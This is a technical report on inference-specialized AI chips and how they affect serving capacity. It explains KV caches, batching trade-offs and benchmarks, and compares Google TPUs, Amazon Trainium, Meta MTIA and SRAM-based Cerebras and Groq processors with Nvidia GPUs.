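# Inference-specialized accelerators and their effect on projected AI serving capacity

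## How a chip serves a language model and how serving is measured

An inference-specialized accelerator is a processor designed to run AI models, above all large language models, and is less flexible than a graphics processing unit (GPU) as a result. Inference, or serving, means running a finished model to answer requests, while training is the earlier job of making the model. GPUs, mostly Nvidia's, still take roughly 80% of accelerator revenue, according to an estimate cited in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). The alternatives include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, Meta's MTIA, Cerebras's wafer-sized processor, Groq's LPU and, since June 2026, OpenAI's Jalapeño. Whether such chips let the world serve more AI output, or mainly change who sells the hardware, depends first on how a chip answers a request and what slows it down.

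### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model processes text as tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in layers. To process a token, the hardware multiplies the token's data by each layer's weights in turn.

Answering a request takes two stages. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token is part of the input for the next.

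A store of intermediate results, called the KV cache, connects the stages. In every layer, the model computes a key and a value for each token, each a short list of numbers. To produce a later token, it compares that token with all the earlier keys and mixes the earlier values accordingly, a step called attention. The keys and values of old tokens never change, so the server keeps them in the cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token in the prompt and answer.

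It can get very large. Patel and Singh give its size for one request as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. For Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 140 GB of weights at 16-bit precision, that comes to 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens and 43 GB at about 128,000. GPT-3, an older design in which every attention head has its own keys and values, would need 618 GB at the longer length (far beyond what it could actually accept), against 350 GB of weights. Model designers have since cut the cache down. In many newer models, groups of heads share their keys and values. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses keys and values together into one short list, which shrinks the cache by about a factor of ten.

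### Compute time or data-movement time

Most AI chips keep the weights and the cache in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. In either stage the hardware has to move numbers out of HBM and do arithmetic on them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an analysis from a research group that tracks AI trends, takes the length of a stage to be whichever of the two jobs lasts longer:

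stage time = max(compute time, data-movement time)

The simplification is fairly harmless. Often one of the two times is so much longer that adding the other would change little. When they are close, the chip can load the next layer's weights while it computes the current layer.

Prefill is usually limited by compute, because the chip loads each weight once and uses it on thousands of prompt tokens. Decode is limited by data movement, because for a single user the chip must load the cache and every weight it needs to produce just one token. In a simulation in *SPAD* (2025), a design study of separate prefill and decode chips, removing half the cores from a modeled Nvidia H100 lengthened decode by only 22%. Compute has also been growing faster than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, note that the 64-bit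 arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

The standard remedy is batching. A server processes many users' requests together, so that reading the weights from memory once produces a token for each request. The number of requests processed together is the batch size.

### A worked example: Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 NVL72

Epoch AI applies the rule to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, running on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the 384 alternative blocks of weights in each expert layer. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* (2026), a model card, lists 1 trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active per token. NVIDIA gives the rack 13.4 TB of HBM, 576 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 720 PFLOP/s (720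 million billion operations per second) in FP4, a 4-bit number format. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 500 GB. Loading 500 GB at 576 TB/s takes 0.87 milliseconds, and this time is the same for every decode step unless the batch is very small. Below about 100 users, some experts have no token to process, so their weights can stay in memory and loading takes less time. With 100 users in the batch, each user's share of the weight-loading time is 8.7 microseconds per token, and with 1,000 users it is under 1 microsecond.

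Each user has a separate KV cache, so the time spent reading it is not shared across the batch. At an average length of 8,500 tokens, each cache is roughly 0.27 GB, and reading it adds about half a microsecond per user to each step. Over the 1,000 steps of an answer, data movement for a batch of B users therefore takes about 869 + 0.5B milliseconds.

Now the arithmetic. Prefill takes about 1 millisecond per user. For decode, Epoch's article prints two different figures, 0.3B milliseconds where it derives the term and 0.5B where it uses it. The model's dimensions settle the matter:

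- Two operations for each of 32 billion active weights make 64 billion per token, or 0.09 microseconds at the FP4 speed.
- Attention over 8,500 tokens, with 64 heads, 61 layers and a compressed list of 512 numbers that each head uses twice, takes about 68 billion operations. Epoch assumes the 8-bit format FP8 here. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell*, a specification page from a chip research firm, puts each GPU's FP8 speed at 5 PFLOP/s, which makes 360 for the rack, and the time 0.19 microseconds.

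The sum is 0.28 microseconds per token, or 0.28 milliseconds per answer. So 0.3B is right, but it covers the full 1,000 tokens, not "each decoding step" as the article says. The 0.5B may have been copied by mistake from the neighboring bandwidth term, which has the same coefficient.

A server can overlap prefill and decode instead of running them in turn. With chunked prefill, it processes pieces of the next prompts during the decode steps of the current batch, so the arithmetic units have work while the memory system is busy. For B users, a full cycle then takes the larger of total compute time and total data-movement time, max(1.3B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds. The two times are equal at about 1,090 users.

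| Users in the batch | Time for 1,000 tokens each | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 500 | 1.12 s | 447,000 | 894 |
| 1,090 | 1.42 s | 769,000 | 706 |
| 2,000 | 2.60 s | 769,000 | 385 |

Up to the crossover, a larger batch produces more tokens from the same rack. Past it, the arithmetic units are fully used, so adding a user only slows the others. With the article's 0.5B, the crossover comes at 870 users, the figure Epoch gives, and 667,000 tokens per second. The curve has the same shape with either value.

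Prefill creates this ceiling. Each extra user adds 0.5 milliseconds of data movement to decode but only 0.3 milliseconds of arithmetic, so decode alone would be limited by bandwidth at any batch size. Memory capacity isn't the constraint either, since 1,090 caches of this size fill about 0.3 TB of the rack's 13.4 TB. Longer prompts lower the ceiling sharply because attention arithmetic grows with the square of prompt length. At 25,000 input tokens, Epoch's crossover falls from 869 users to 130.

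These are ideal figures, and two corrections pull in opposite directions. Speculative decoding has a small draft model guess several tokens ahead, which the main model then checks in a single pass. Epoch estimates that it triples decode throughput at a fixed batch size and raises the total by a factor of 1.6 to 2 where bandwidth is the limit. Against that, real systems fall well short of their specifications. Epoch fitted its formulas to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a model with the same architecture, and found that the GPUs reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, with a further 5 milliseconds of overhead per step. (The 30% also absorbs the time for traffic between GPUs, which the formulas leave out.)

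For the full model before this fitting, Epoch gives 610,000 tokens per second per rack in one passage and 640,000 in another. The short formulas leave out too much to determine which is right. The fitting lowers the estimate to 400,000, a much larger change than the difference between those two figures. The lower estimate is still partly an extrapolation, since the largest test runs used much less than a whole rack.

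The overhead also favors larger batches, because it adds the same five milliseconds to each step regardless of batch size. That is almost six times as long as loading the weights takes, and without speculative decoding it limits every user to less than 200 tokens per second, so the per-user speeds in the table are unattainable. Epoch requires at least 35 tokens per second for each user. A rack that produced 400,000 tokens per second, with each user at exactly that minimum, would serve about 11,400 users at once, ten times the number at the ideal crossover.

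### Throughput against interactivity

Throughput is the number of tokens per second that a chip or system produces for all its users together. Interactivity is the number that one user sees. Large batches raise throughput and lower interactivity, and an operator can choose any point in between. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX™*, compare a city bus with a Ferrari: the two may cost about the same to own, but the bus divides the cost among dozens of passengers. A serving system likewise costs a fixed amount per hour, so the price of a token follows directly from throughput:

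cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000

The hourly cost is the total cost of ownership (TCO), which spreads the costs of purchase, hosting and power over the system's working life. In an example with invented numbers, Chen and colleagues suppose that an Nvidia B200 has 1.5 times the throughput of an AMD MI355X but twice the hourly cost, which would make the MI355X the better buy.

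A chip's serving performance is therefore a curve of throughput against interactivity. The useful part is the Pareto frontier, the set of configurations where neither measure can be improved without worsening the other. Two chips' frontiers can cross, so comparing one point from each can mislead a buyer about which chip is better. Such a comparison can also show a lead that has no practical value. Chen and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a GPU with four times its rival's throughput at 5 tokens per second per user, which is too slow for a chatbot.

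The length of the context matters at least as much. Epoch estimates that the same Blackwell racks produce 40 times fewer output tokens with prompts of 128,000 tokens than with prompts of 8,000. The number format also matters. FP4 uses half as many bytes per weight as FP8 and doubles the arithmetic speed of a Blackwell GPU, at some risk to accuracy. Reported token counts can cover output alone or input and output together, and for work with long prompts the two counts differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

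Vendors publish the conditions behind their performance claims, usually in small print. NVIDIA advertises 30 times faster inference for the GB200 NVL72. According to the footnote, this is projected performance relative to H100 servers, for prompts of 32,768 tokens and answers of 1,024, with 5 seconds to the first token and 50 milliseconds for each token after it (20 tokens per second). Nothing in the claim is improper, but it compares the two systems under only one set of conditions, and a slower service or a shorter prompt would give a different figure.

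### InferenceX and AgentX

The broadest public attempt to measure whole curves is InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis launched in October 2025 under the name InferenceMAX. For each combination of chip, model, number format and serving software, it starts a server, sends it requests, and repeats the test with increasing numbers of users and different ways of splitting the model across chips. The best points form the frontier. SemiAnalysis then divides throughput by its own estimates of TCO and of power. The launch version estimated power by adding the building's overhead to the rated maximum draw of every component. A chip in decode rarely reaches its rated maximum, so this estimate measures the power capacity an operator must reserve rather than the electricity used.

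The original workloads had fixed lengths: 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out to represent chat, 1,024 in and 8,192 out for reasoning, and 8,192 in and 1,024 out for summarizing. The prompts were random sequences, so no request could reuse another's cache. This was a clean test of chips and low-level software, but it did not reflect how coding agents work. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every turn with a little added at the end, so the server has already processed nearly all of the prompt.

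In August, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) introduced AgentX, which replays recorded coding-agent sessions. The firm's staff recorded their own use of coding agents through a proxy, and the published dataset contains 393 sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code. To protect privacy, the dataset replaces each block of 64 tokens with a code, and the replay fills the blocks with synthetic text. This preserves the lengths, pauses and pattern of repetition. It also preserves subagents, which are helper conversations that the main agent starts and often waits for. Subagents appear in 44% of the sessions.

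In the runs on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. Across the whole dataset, the medians are 142,000 and 444. Token counts vary with the model's tokenizer, and slower systems complete fewer of the sessions in the allotted time. Each run begins partway through each conversation with a warmup that fills the cache, followed by one hour of measurement. The tester sets the load by choosing how many sessions are live at once, which can be fewer than the number of requests in flight. A marker at the start of each replayed conversation prevents the server from reusing the cache from an earlier replay. Synthetic text would also distort speculative decoding, so the benchmark fixes the share of accepted guesses at a level SemiAnalysis measured on real coding tasks.

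When agents reuse cached prompts, memory capacity and bandwidth are more likely than arithmetic to limit serving. In one test reported by Quilici and colleagues, reloading a 32,000-token prefix from ordinary server memory took 0.32 seconds, against about 2.5 seconds to compute it again. A server skips most of prefill if it can hold every live session's cache. Otherwise, it must fetch the cache from slower memory or redo the work. With 384 live sessions, a server of Nvidia B300s had 91% of the tokens it needed in HBM. A server of B200s, which have less HBM, had 73% with about half as many sessions and drew nearly 20% more from ordinary memory. Epoch's example treats each request as a single turn and computes every prompt from scratch, which considerably overstates the arithmetic for agents.

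With prompts this long, time to first token needs to be measured separately, and some configurations reach high throughput only by making users wait. Quilici and colleagues put the normal range for this wait in production at 0.2 to 5 seconds for the slowest tenth of requests. They therefore advise considering both interactivity and time to first token when reading any AgentX result.

The benchmark's sessions came from one firm's staff, mostly using one coding tool, and chip makers now tune their software to the benchmark, although SemiAnalysis argues that most of the improvements carry over to real traffic. A more serious limit for comparing specialized chips is that the benchmark leaves out several of them. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* lists Google's TPU7x and OpenAI's Jalapeño beside the Nvidia and AMD GPUs, but not Trainium, Cerebras or Groq, so figures for those have to come from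 their makers or from other tests.

### Which chips count as specialized

A specialized accelerator is an AI chip designed for a narrower range of work than a GPU. It may train models as well as serve them, as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium do. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, wrote in January 2026 that no GPU or TPU had yet been designed solely for language-model inference, and that the inference versions had been scaled-down training systems.

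OpenAI (2026) describes Jalapeño as a blank-slate design for language-model inference. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the chip is not meant for training new models, which leaves the company dependent on Nvidia and others for training. An owner can move a TPU between training and serving as demand shifts, but a chip like Jalapeño adds only to serving capacity.

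GPUs are changing too. Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, still handles both training and inference, but Tom's Hardware describes it as an inference-focused design with 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth. That is 2.75 times the 8 TB/s of a GPU in the GB200 rack, while peak FP4 speed rose 2.5 times, so bandwidth has for once grown slightly faster than arithmetic speed. Nvidia also planned a GPU for prefill alone, the Rubin CPX, but dropped it from its presentations in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). Slides at the same event showed Groq processors instead. By August, Nvidia, the largest maker of GPUs, had its own specialized accelerator in full production, the Groq 3 LPX, which handles low-latency decode alongside Rubin.

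## How Google's, Amazon's and Meta's accelerators differ from a GPU

Google revealed its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in May 2016, a plug-in card that could run trained models but not train new ones. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google's own engineers, puts its performance per watt at 30 times that of the GPUs of its day. The specifications of current chips show no gap of that size. The designs have grown more alike since 2016: Nvidia added dedicated matrix-multiplication hardware to its GPUs in 2017, and Google replaced the first TPU's ordinary memory with HBM in the second version. The remaining differences are mostly in how a chip supplies data to its arithmetic units and controls them.

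### A matrix multiplication inside a TPU

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model multiplies a matrix of weights by a matrix of activations, the numbers that represent the tokens in progress. A TPU does this in a systolic array, a grid of thousands of small arithmetic cells in which each cell passes its results straight to its neighbor. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of an online textbook from Google, describes the sequence:

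1. The chip copies a block of weights and a block of activations from HBM into vector memory (VMEM), a store of SRAM on the chip itself.
2. The weights move from VMEM into the grid, one to a cell, and stay there.
3. The activations stream in from the side. Each cell multiplies the activation passing through it by its own weight, adds the sum arriving from the cell above, and hands the new sum to the cell below.
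4. Finished sums leave at the bottom edge and return to VMEM, then to HBM.

In a grid of two rows and two columns, the top left cell multiplies the first activation by its weight and passes the product down. The cell below multiplies the second activation by its own weight and adds the two products, which gives one number in the result. Neither cell reads from or writes to memory between these steps. In a 128 × 128 array, 16,384 cells each do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, and each activation passes through 128 cells after being read once.

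Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* contrasts the TPU with a GPU, whose thousands of arithmetic units have to read their inputs from registers or shared memory for every calculation. This accurately describes a GPU's general-purpose units, but they do little of the computation in a language model. *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of the textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a modern GPU as a set of cores that specialize in matrix multiplication, connected to HBM, which is nearly how the textbook describes a TPU. A clearer difference is that a TPU has fewer, larger cores. An Nvidia B200 has 148, while Ironwood, Google's current TPU, has two.

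Large arrays need less control circuitry and fewer reads per multiplication, but they waste capacity on small matrices. The newest TPUs have 256 × 256 arrays, so a weight matrix with 128 rows leaves half the array idle.

### What a TPU leaves out

A GPU's hardware determines which data to keep in caches close to the cores. It also has schedulers that switch between many small tasks to keep the cores busy while data arrives from memory. A TPU has little of this hardware. Its compiler, XLA, determines in advance which block of data to load into VMEM and when. Separate copying circuits move the data while the array processes the previous block. If the data is late, the program waits for a signal that it has arrived.

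TPUs also lack the wide number formats that scientific computing needs, and they don't run programs compiled for earlier generations. Jouppi and colleagues call this compatibility unnecessary because the owner can recompile a model.

These accelerators are worse than GPUs at running irregular programs. How To Scale Your Model describes a TPU generation in which a single control unit directs 2,048 vector arithmetic units and four matrix arrays. Having so little control hardware for so much arithmetic makes the chip efficient, but it can't easily process each piece of data differently depending on its value. A GPU does this much better because it has many independent cores. Engineers may also need to write a special routine before a new kind of model layer runs fast on a TPU, although GPUs have this problem too.

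VMEM also affects how many users a chip needs before it works efficiently. In the textbook's exercise on the TPU v5e, an older inference chip, reading a 67 MB weight matrix from HBM means the chip needs about 271 tokens in the batch to keep its arithmetic fully busy. With the weights in VMEM, which is roughly 22 times faster, it needs only 11 tokens, or closer to 20 in practice. But Ironwood has only 128 MB of VMEM, so most of a large model has to stay in HBM.

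Jouppi and colleagues report that the TPU's rigid design has kept up with changes in models, although sceptics of the first TPUs expected it to go out of date. In 2016 the simplest kind of neural network made up 61% of Google's workload. By 2026 Transformers, the family that includes today's language models, made up 74%, and every later training TPU had kept the basic layout of 2017's TPU v2. Google is an unusually favorable setting for such a design, though, because it develops its chips, compiler and models together, which gives its researchers reason to favor models that suit the hardware. An outside customer with an unusual model has less assurance that the hardware will suit it.

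### SparseCores and the links between chips

Some jobs, such as the lookups in a recommendation model, don't fit a matrix array. The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user, video or product, and each request needs a handful of entries scattered across an enormous table. Google added SparseCores to handle these lookups. Each one contains 16 small processors with their own channels to HBM, which can fetch scattered entries, combine them and write them back while the matrix arrays do other work. SparseCores take up about 5% of the chip's area and use about 5% of its power, according to Jouppi and colleagues.

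For language models, the SparseCores now handle many collectives, operations in which a group of chips exchange or add up their partial results. They also pick the largest values from a list, a step in choosing experts or the next token, and run small irregular parts of decode.

Each Ironwood chip has six links to other chips, each carrying 100 GB/s in each direction, for a total of 1.2 TB/s. The links connect it to its nearest neighbors in a 3D torus, a three-dimensional grid whose opposite faces are joined. Each chip contains its own router, so the grid needs no separate switch chips. An Nvidia rack instead uses switches that let any GPU reach any other in one hop.

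A torus is easy to extend because each chip needs the same number of links however large the network gets. Ironwood pods go up to 9,216 chips, compared with 72 GPUs in the GB200 rack. But data sent to a distant chip must pass through many others.

Google makes the grid more flexible with optical circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to redirect light between racks. Each rack holds a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, and the switches can join any cubes into a larger grid. A full pod has 144 cubes, enough for four jobs of 2,048 chips with 16 cubes to spare. When a chip fails, operators swap in another cube instead of losing the job.

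### Ironwood

Ironwood, also called TPU7x, is the newest TPU that Google lists as generally available. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 192 GB of HBM with about 7.4 TB/s of bandwidth, and peak speeds of 4.6 PFLOP/s in FP8 and half that in 16-bit arithmetic. These specifications are close to those of a Blackwell GPU, and in a SemiAnalysis test Ironwood delivered up to 50% better performance per dollar than the B200 and B300.

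Google's Ironwood chip consists of two pieces of silicon, each with one large core, two SparseCores and 96 GB of memory. In earlier generations, software could treat a chip's two cores as one processor with shared memory. Google split Ironwood in two to reduce manufacturing costs, so programmers see two devices per chip and have to manage the traffic between them.

Its power draw is less certain. Patel and Singh give roughly 600 W per chip. The chip-analysis site xpu.pub estimates about 1 kW per chip from Google's statement that a full pod needs nearly 10 MW, but the pod figure might include the host computers and the network.

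The table in Jouppi and colleagues provides another check on Ironwood's power. In it, the rated power of an Ironwood pod is 123 times that of a 256-chip TPU v2 pod, or 3.4 times as much per chip. Google has elsewhere rated TPU v2 at 280 W, which implies around 960 W for Ironwood, so the higher figure is the better guide.

### The eighth generation: separate chips for training and inference

In April 2026 Google announced two chips at once, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, list the specifications. The 8t has more arithmetic, 12.6 PFLOP/s in FP4 against 10.1 for the 8i. The 8i has more of everything that decode needs:

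- 288 GB of HBM against 216 GB
- 8.6 TB/s of HBM bandwidth against 6.5 TB/s
- 384 MB of on-chip SRAM against 128 MB

Google's TPUv8 for inference is larger than the one for training and has eight stacks of HBM instead of six, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

Google says the TPU 8t and TPU 8i both support the whole range of work from training to serving, so the split between them is looser than their names suggest. In November it added the TPU 8tx, which uses the 8t's silicon for confidential inference, and the TPU 8i Max, which puts two 8i chips in one package. None of the four was generally available in mid-November, when Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* marked them all "Coming soon".

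#### Native FP4

A chip without native FP4 can still store weights in four bits, but it has to convert them to a wider format before multiplying. Storing them this way halves the weight traffic in decode relative to FP8 but doesn't speed up the arithmetic. With native FP4, the arrays multiply the four-bit numbers directly at twice the FP8 rate, which also shortens prefill. Four-bit weights help decode less when contexts are long, because much of the traffic is then the KV cache, which often stays in eight bits.

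The number format accounts for most of the apparent jump in speed. If the 8i runs FP8 at half its FP4 rate, it reaches about 5 PFLOP/s, only 9% more than Ironwood. The 8i's HBM bandwidth is 17% higher than Ironwood's, and the 8t's is lower. The format also affects the comparison one generation earlier. Jouppi and colleagues report that Ironwood has about six times the peak performance per watt of the TPU v5p, but they use Ironwood's FP8 speed, and the v5p ran FP8 no faster than 16-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, their figures give a ratio of 2.8.

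Models that tolerate the narrower format do get these gains. But each gain is available only once, and GPU makers can get it too, as Nvidia already did with Blackwell.

#### A network with fewer hops

Mixture-of-experts models create a problem for the torus because the experts sit on different chips, so in every layer each token's data has to travel to its chosen experts and back. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the farthest chip is halfway around the ring in each dimension, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops away.

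The 8i replaces the torus with a layout named Boardfly. Four chips form a board, eight boards form a group of 32 chips, and optical switches connect up to 36 groups into a pod of 1,152. No two chips are more than seven hops apart. Because all four chips on a board are directly linked, data needs at most three hops (within the board, to another board, and within that board) to reach the right optical link, one to cross it, and three more to reach its destination.

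How much this matters depends on the time per hop. *How To Scale Your Model* uses about 1 microsecond for the TPU v5e. At that speed, two trips per layer over the longest route would take Kimi K2.6, which has 61 layers, about 2 milliseconds per token in the torus and 0.9 in Boardfly. Loading all of Kimi's weights on a GB200 rack takes 0.87 milliseconds, so the hops could take longer than loading the weights. A newer chip may have faster hops, and most routes are shorter than the longest one. Google estimates a latency improvement of up to 50% for communication-heavy work.

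The 8i also replaces the SparseCores with a Collectives Acceleration Engine, which adds up results from different chips beside the network links, without sending them through the main cores or HBM. Google says this cuts the on-chip delay of a collective fivefold. A recommendation model with large embedding tables would presumably run better on the 8t, which keeps its SparseCores.

#### The larger SRAM

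Google says it sized the 8i's SRAM so that more of the KV cache can stay on the chip. The benefit depends heavily on context length. Kimi's cache takes about 0.27 GB for a request of 8,500 tokens, so one chip's SRAM can hold only one such request. At 88,000 tokens, the median in the AgentX runs, the cache would take 2.8 GB, more than the SRAM of seven chips. With hundreds of agents connected at once, nearly all of the cache will be in HBM, and the SRAM will mainly hold the data the chip is about to use.

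### Amazon: from Inferentia to Trainium

Amazon was one of several companies that began developing an inference chip after Google revealed the TPU. It began renting out its chip, Inferentia, in 2019 for the image, speech and small language models of the time. The first version, like the first TPU, used ordinary memory instead of HBM. Amazon later released Trainium, a separate chip for training.

Amazon's split between Inferentia for inference and Trainium for training didn't last, because the hardware was nearly the same. Inferentia2, from 2023, had the same type and number of cores as the first Trainium, the same 32 GB of HBM and the same 820 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The main difference was that Trainium had more bandwidth between chips. Language models then outgrew single chips, so serving them also required the large memories and fast links that Amazon was already building for training.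 Trainium2 tripled the memory to 96 GB. Amazon has since sold its new serving hardware under the Trainium name.

Trainium3, the generation now in service, has eight cores, each with a 128 × 128 systolic array, separate units for vector work and irregular operations, and software-managed SRAM. Amazon rates the chip at 2.5 PFLOP/s in FP8, with 144 GB of HBM and 4.9 TB/s of bandwidth. It accepts FP4 but runs it no faster than FP8, so four-bit weights save only memory traffic. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) recall in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that they nicknamed it "the Amazon Basics TPU", after the retailer's house brand. It closely resembles Google's TPU in its systolic arrays, compiler-managed memory, HBM and proprietary links, but its cores are smaller and more numerous, which should waste less compute on small matrices.

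Amazon's networking has moved in the same direction as Google's. Trainium2 servers connected their chips in a torus, while the largest Trainium3 servers connect 144 chips through switches. Mixture-of-experts models are the most likely reason for both companies' changes.

Amazon described its next chip, Trainium4, at its re:Invent conference in early December. According to *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, Trainium4 will have 10 times the computing performance of Trainium3, 5 times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory capacity, with up to 1,152 chips linked together. A year earlier, the targets were 6 times the performance and 4 times the bandwidth. The new multiples imply about 25 PFLOP/s, 24.5 TB/s and 288 GB per chip. If the performance figure refers to FP4, as the earlier target did, part of the tenfold gain again comes from the number format.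 Amazon plans to release the chip in the second half of 2027, so it will compete with the GPUs Nvidia sells then rather than today's Blackwell GPUs.

Amazon has taken a different approach to low latency. Its press release *亚马逊发布更快的AI推理芯片Trainium3SR* (2026) describes the Trainium3SR, which combines Trainium3 with a new SRAM-based chip. 智东西 reports that Ergo, an open-weight model Amazon designed alongside the Trainium3SR, can generate 2,200 tokens per second. Amazon evidently concluded that an HBM chip alone could not reach such speeds.

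### Meta's MTIA

Meta built its first Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) chips, introduced in 2023, to run the ranking and recommendation models that choose posts and advertisements. These models do little arithmetic per byte of data but need large embedding tables. Meta therefore chose LPDDR5, the cheaper memory used in phones and laptops, and added a large amount of SRAM for the data the chip uses most.

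The second generation, announced in 2024, shows how poorly that balance suits a language model. It has 256 MB of SRAM, 128 GB of LPDDR5 and a rated power of only 90 W, but its memory bandwidth is about 0.2 TB/s, a fortieth of a B200's. Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights would fit, at 70 GB, but reading all the weights for each token would take about a third of a second, which limits each user to roughly three tokens per second. Batching would raise total output but not the speed for each user.

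Meta had to change the design to serve language models. In March 2026 it described four chips that use HBM. The MTIA 300, which was already in production, was for training recommendation models. Meta intended the MTIA 400, 450 and 500 mainly for serving generative models, with deployment continuing into 2027. The MTIA family therefore has a long production record in recommendation, but its role in serving language models is recent. Meta has also become a TPU customer (Tom's Hardware, *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*), which suggests that its own chips don't yet cover its needs.

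### The same basic design

The table compares the chips that use HBM with Nvidia's B300 (the top version of Blackwell) and Rubin. Link bandwidth counts both directions. The last column is arithmetic speed divided by memory bandwidth, or the number of operations a chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte from HBM.

| Chip | Peak speed, PFLOP/s | HBM, GB | HBM bandwidth, TB/s | Power, kW | Links, TB/s | Operations per byte |
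|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | 4.6 (FP8) | 192 | 7.4 | about 1 (estimate) | 1.2 | 625 |
| TPU 8t | 12.6 (FP4) | 216 | 6.5 | – | 2.4 | 1,930 |
| TPU 8i | 10.1 (FP4) | 288 | 8.6 | – | 2.4 | 1,170 |
| Trainium3 | 2.5 (FP8 or FP4) | 144 | 4.9 | – | 2.6 | 510 |
| Nvidia B300 | 15 (FP4) | 288 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1,880 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 50 (FP4) | 288 | 22 | 1.8–2.3 (reported) | 3.6 | 2,270 |

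The last column mixes two number formats, which exaggerates the differences between the chips. In FP8, a Blackwell GPU does 5 PFLOP/s with 8 TB/s of bandwidth, or 625 operations per byte, the same as Ironwood. Trainium3 does 510, and the TPU 8i would do about 590 if its FP8 speed is half its FP4 speed. Nvidia, Google and Amazon, working separately, have settled on almost the same balance of compute to bandwidth. Meta's second-generation chip has a much higher ratio, about 1,700 8-bit operations per byte, because it uses phone memory.

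Jouppi and colleagues describe the same convergence from Google's side. They list six TPU features that other AI accelerators later adopted, including systolic arrays, narrow number formats, HBM and custom links between chips. As far as they know, only the optical switches and SparseCores are still unique to TPUs, and Google has already dropped SparseCores from the 8i.

This similarity limits how much the chips can differ in tokens per watt. HBM bandwidth limits decode, so if the chips run the same model, format and batch size and use the same share of their rated bandwidth, tokens per joule in that stage depend on bandwidth per watt. Ironwood has about 7.4 GB/s per watt, assuming the estimated 1 kW, and the B300 has 5.7, so Ironwood leads by a factor of about 1.3. Prefill depends on arithmetic per watt, and Ironwood's lead in FP8 is again about 1.3. In FP4 the B300 does more than twice as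 much arithmetic per watt, because Ironwood doesn't support the format natively.

Reading HBM also takes about the same energy on any processor, something like 4 picojoules per bit, so 8 TB/s uses around 250 W. A rival that matched the B300's output and halved all its other power use would draw about 825 W instead of 1,400 W, improving output per watt by 1.7 times. Halving the rest would be hard because competing processors are made with similar manufacturing processes, mostly by TSMC. Better circuit design brings smaller gains. Amazon reports that AI agents improved the energy efficiency of one important Trainium circuit by 30%, and Google has used AI in the same way to reduce the 8t's power use.

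A newer generation of memory can affect bandwidth more than the choice between a GPU and a TPU. Rubin uses HBM4 and gets about 10 to 12 GB/s per watt, more than Ironwood or the B300. Google's eighth-generation TPUs use the older HBM3e, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. Even the 8i Max, with two chips in a package, would reach about 17 TB/s, compared with Rubin's 22 TB/s.

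Ratings alone don't determine how the chips perform in service. Epoch AI's Blackwell runs reached only 30% of the rated bandwidth, so a chip with better software or faster links could gain more from higher utilization than from any rated advantage in the table. GPUs could gain this way too. A much larger difference would require a chip that seldom reads HBM, and the TPU 8i is far from that. A full pod of 1,152 chips has 442 GB of SRAM in total, less than the 500 GB that Kimi's weights alone occupy in four-bit form.

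## Chips that hold the model in on-chip memory: Cerebras and Groq

Cerebras and Groq make processors that keep the model's weights, and usually the KV cache, in SRAM next to the arithmetic units and have no HBM. They can generate an answer several times faster than a GPU, but SRAM takes up a lot of silicon. A model that fills 4% of the memory in one Nvidia rack needs a dozen of Cerebras's wafers or a thousand of Groq's chips.

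### What SRAM gains and what it costs

Every byte from HBM has to cross a limited number of wires to reach the processor, while SRAM is on the same chip as the processor. A designer can divide the SRAM into thousands of small banks, put each one beside the core that uses it, and run them all at once, so their bandwidths add up.

A B300 takes 36 milliseconds to read its whole memory once (288 GB at 8 TB/s). Cerebras's WSE-3 takes 2.1 microseconds (44 GB at 21 PB/s, or 21,000 TB/s), and Groq's third-generation chip takes 3.3 microseconds (500 MB at 150 TB/s).

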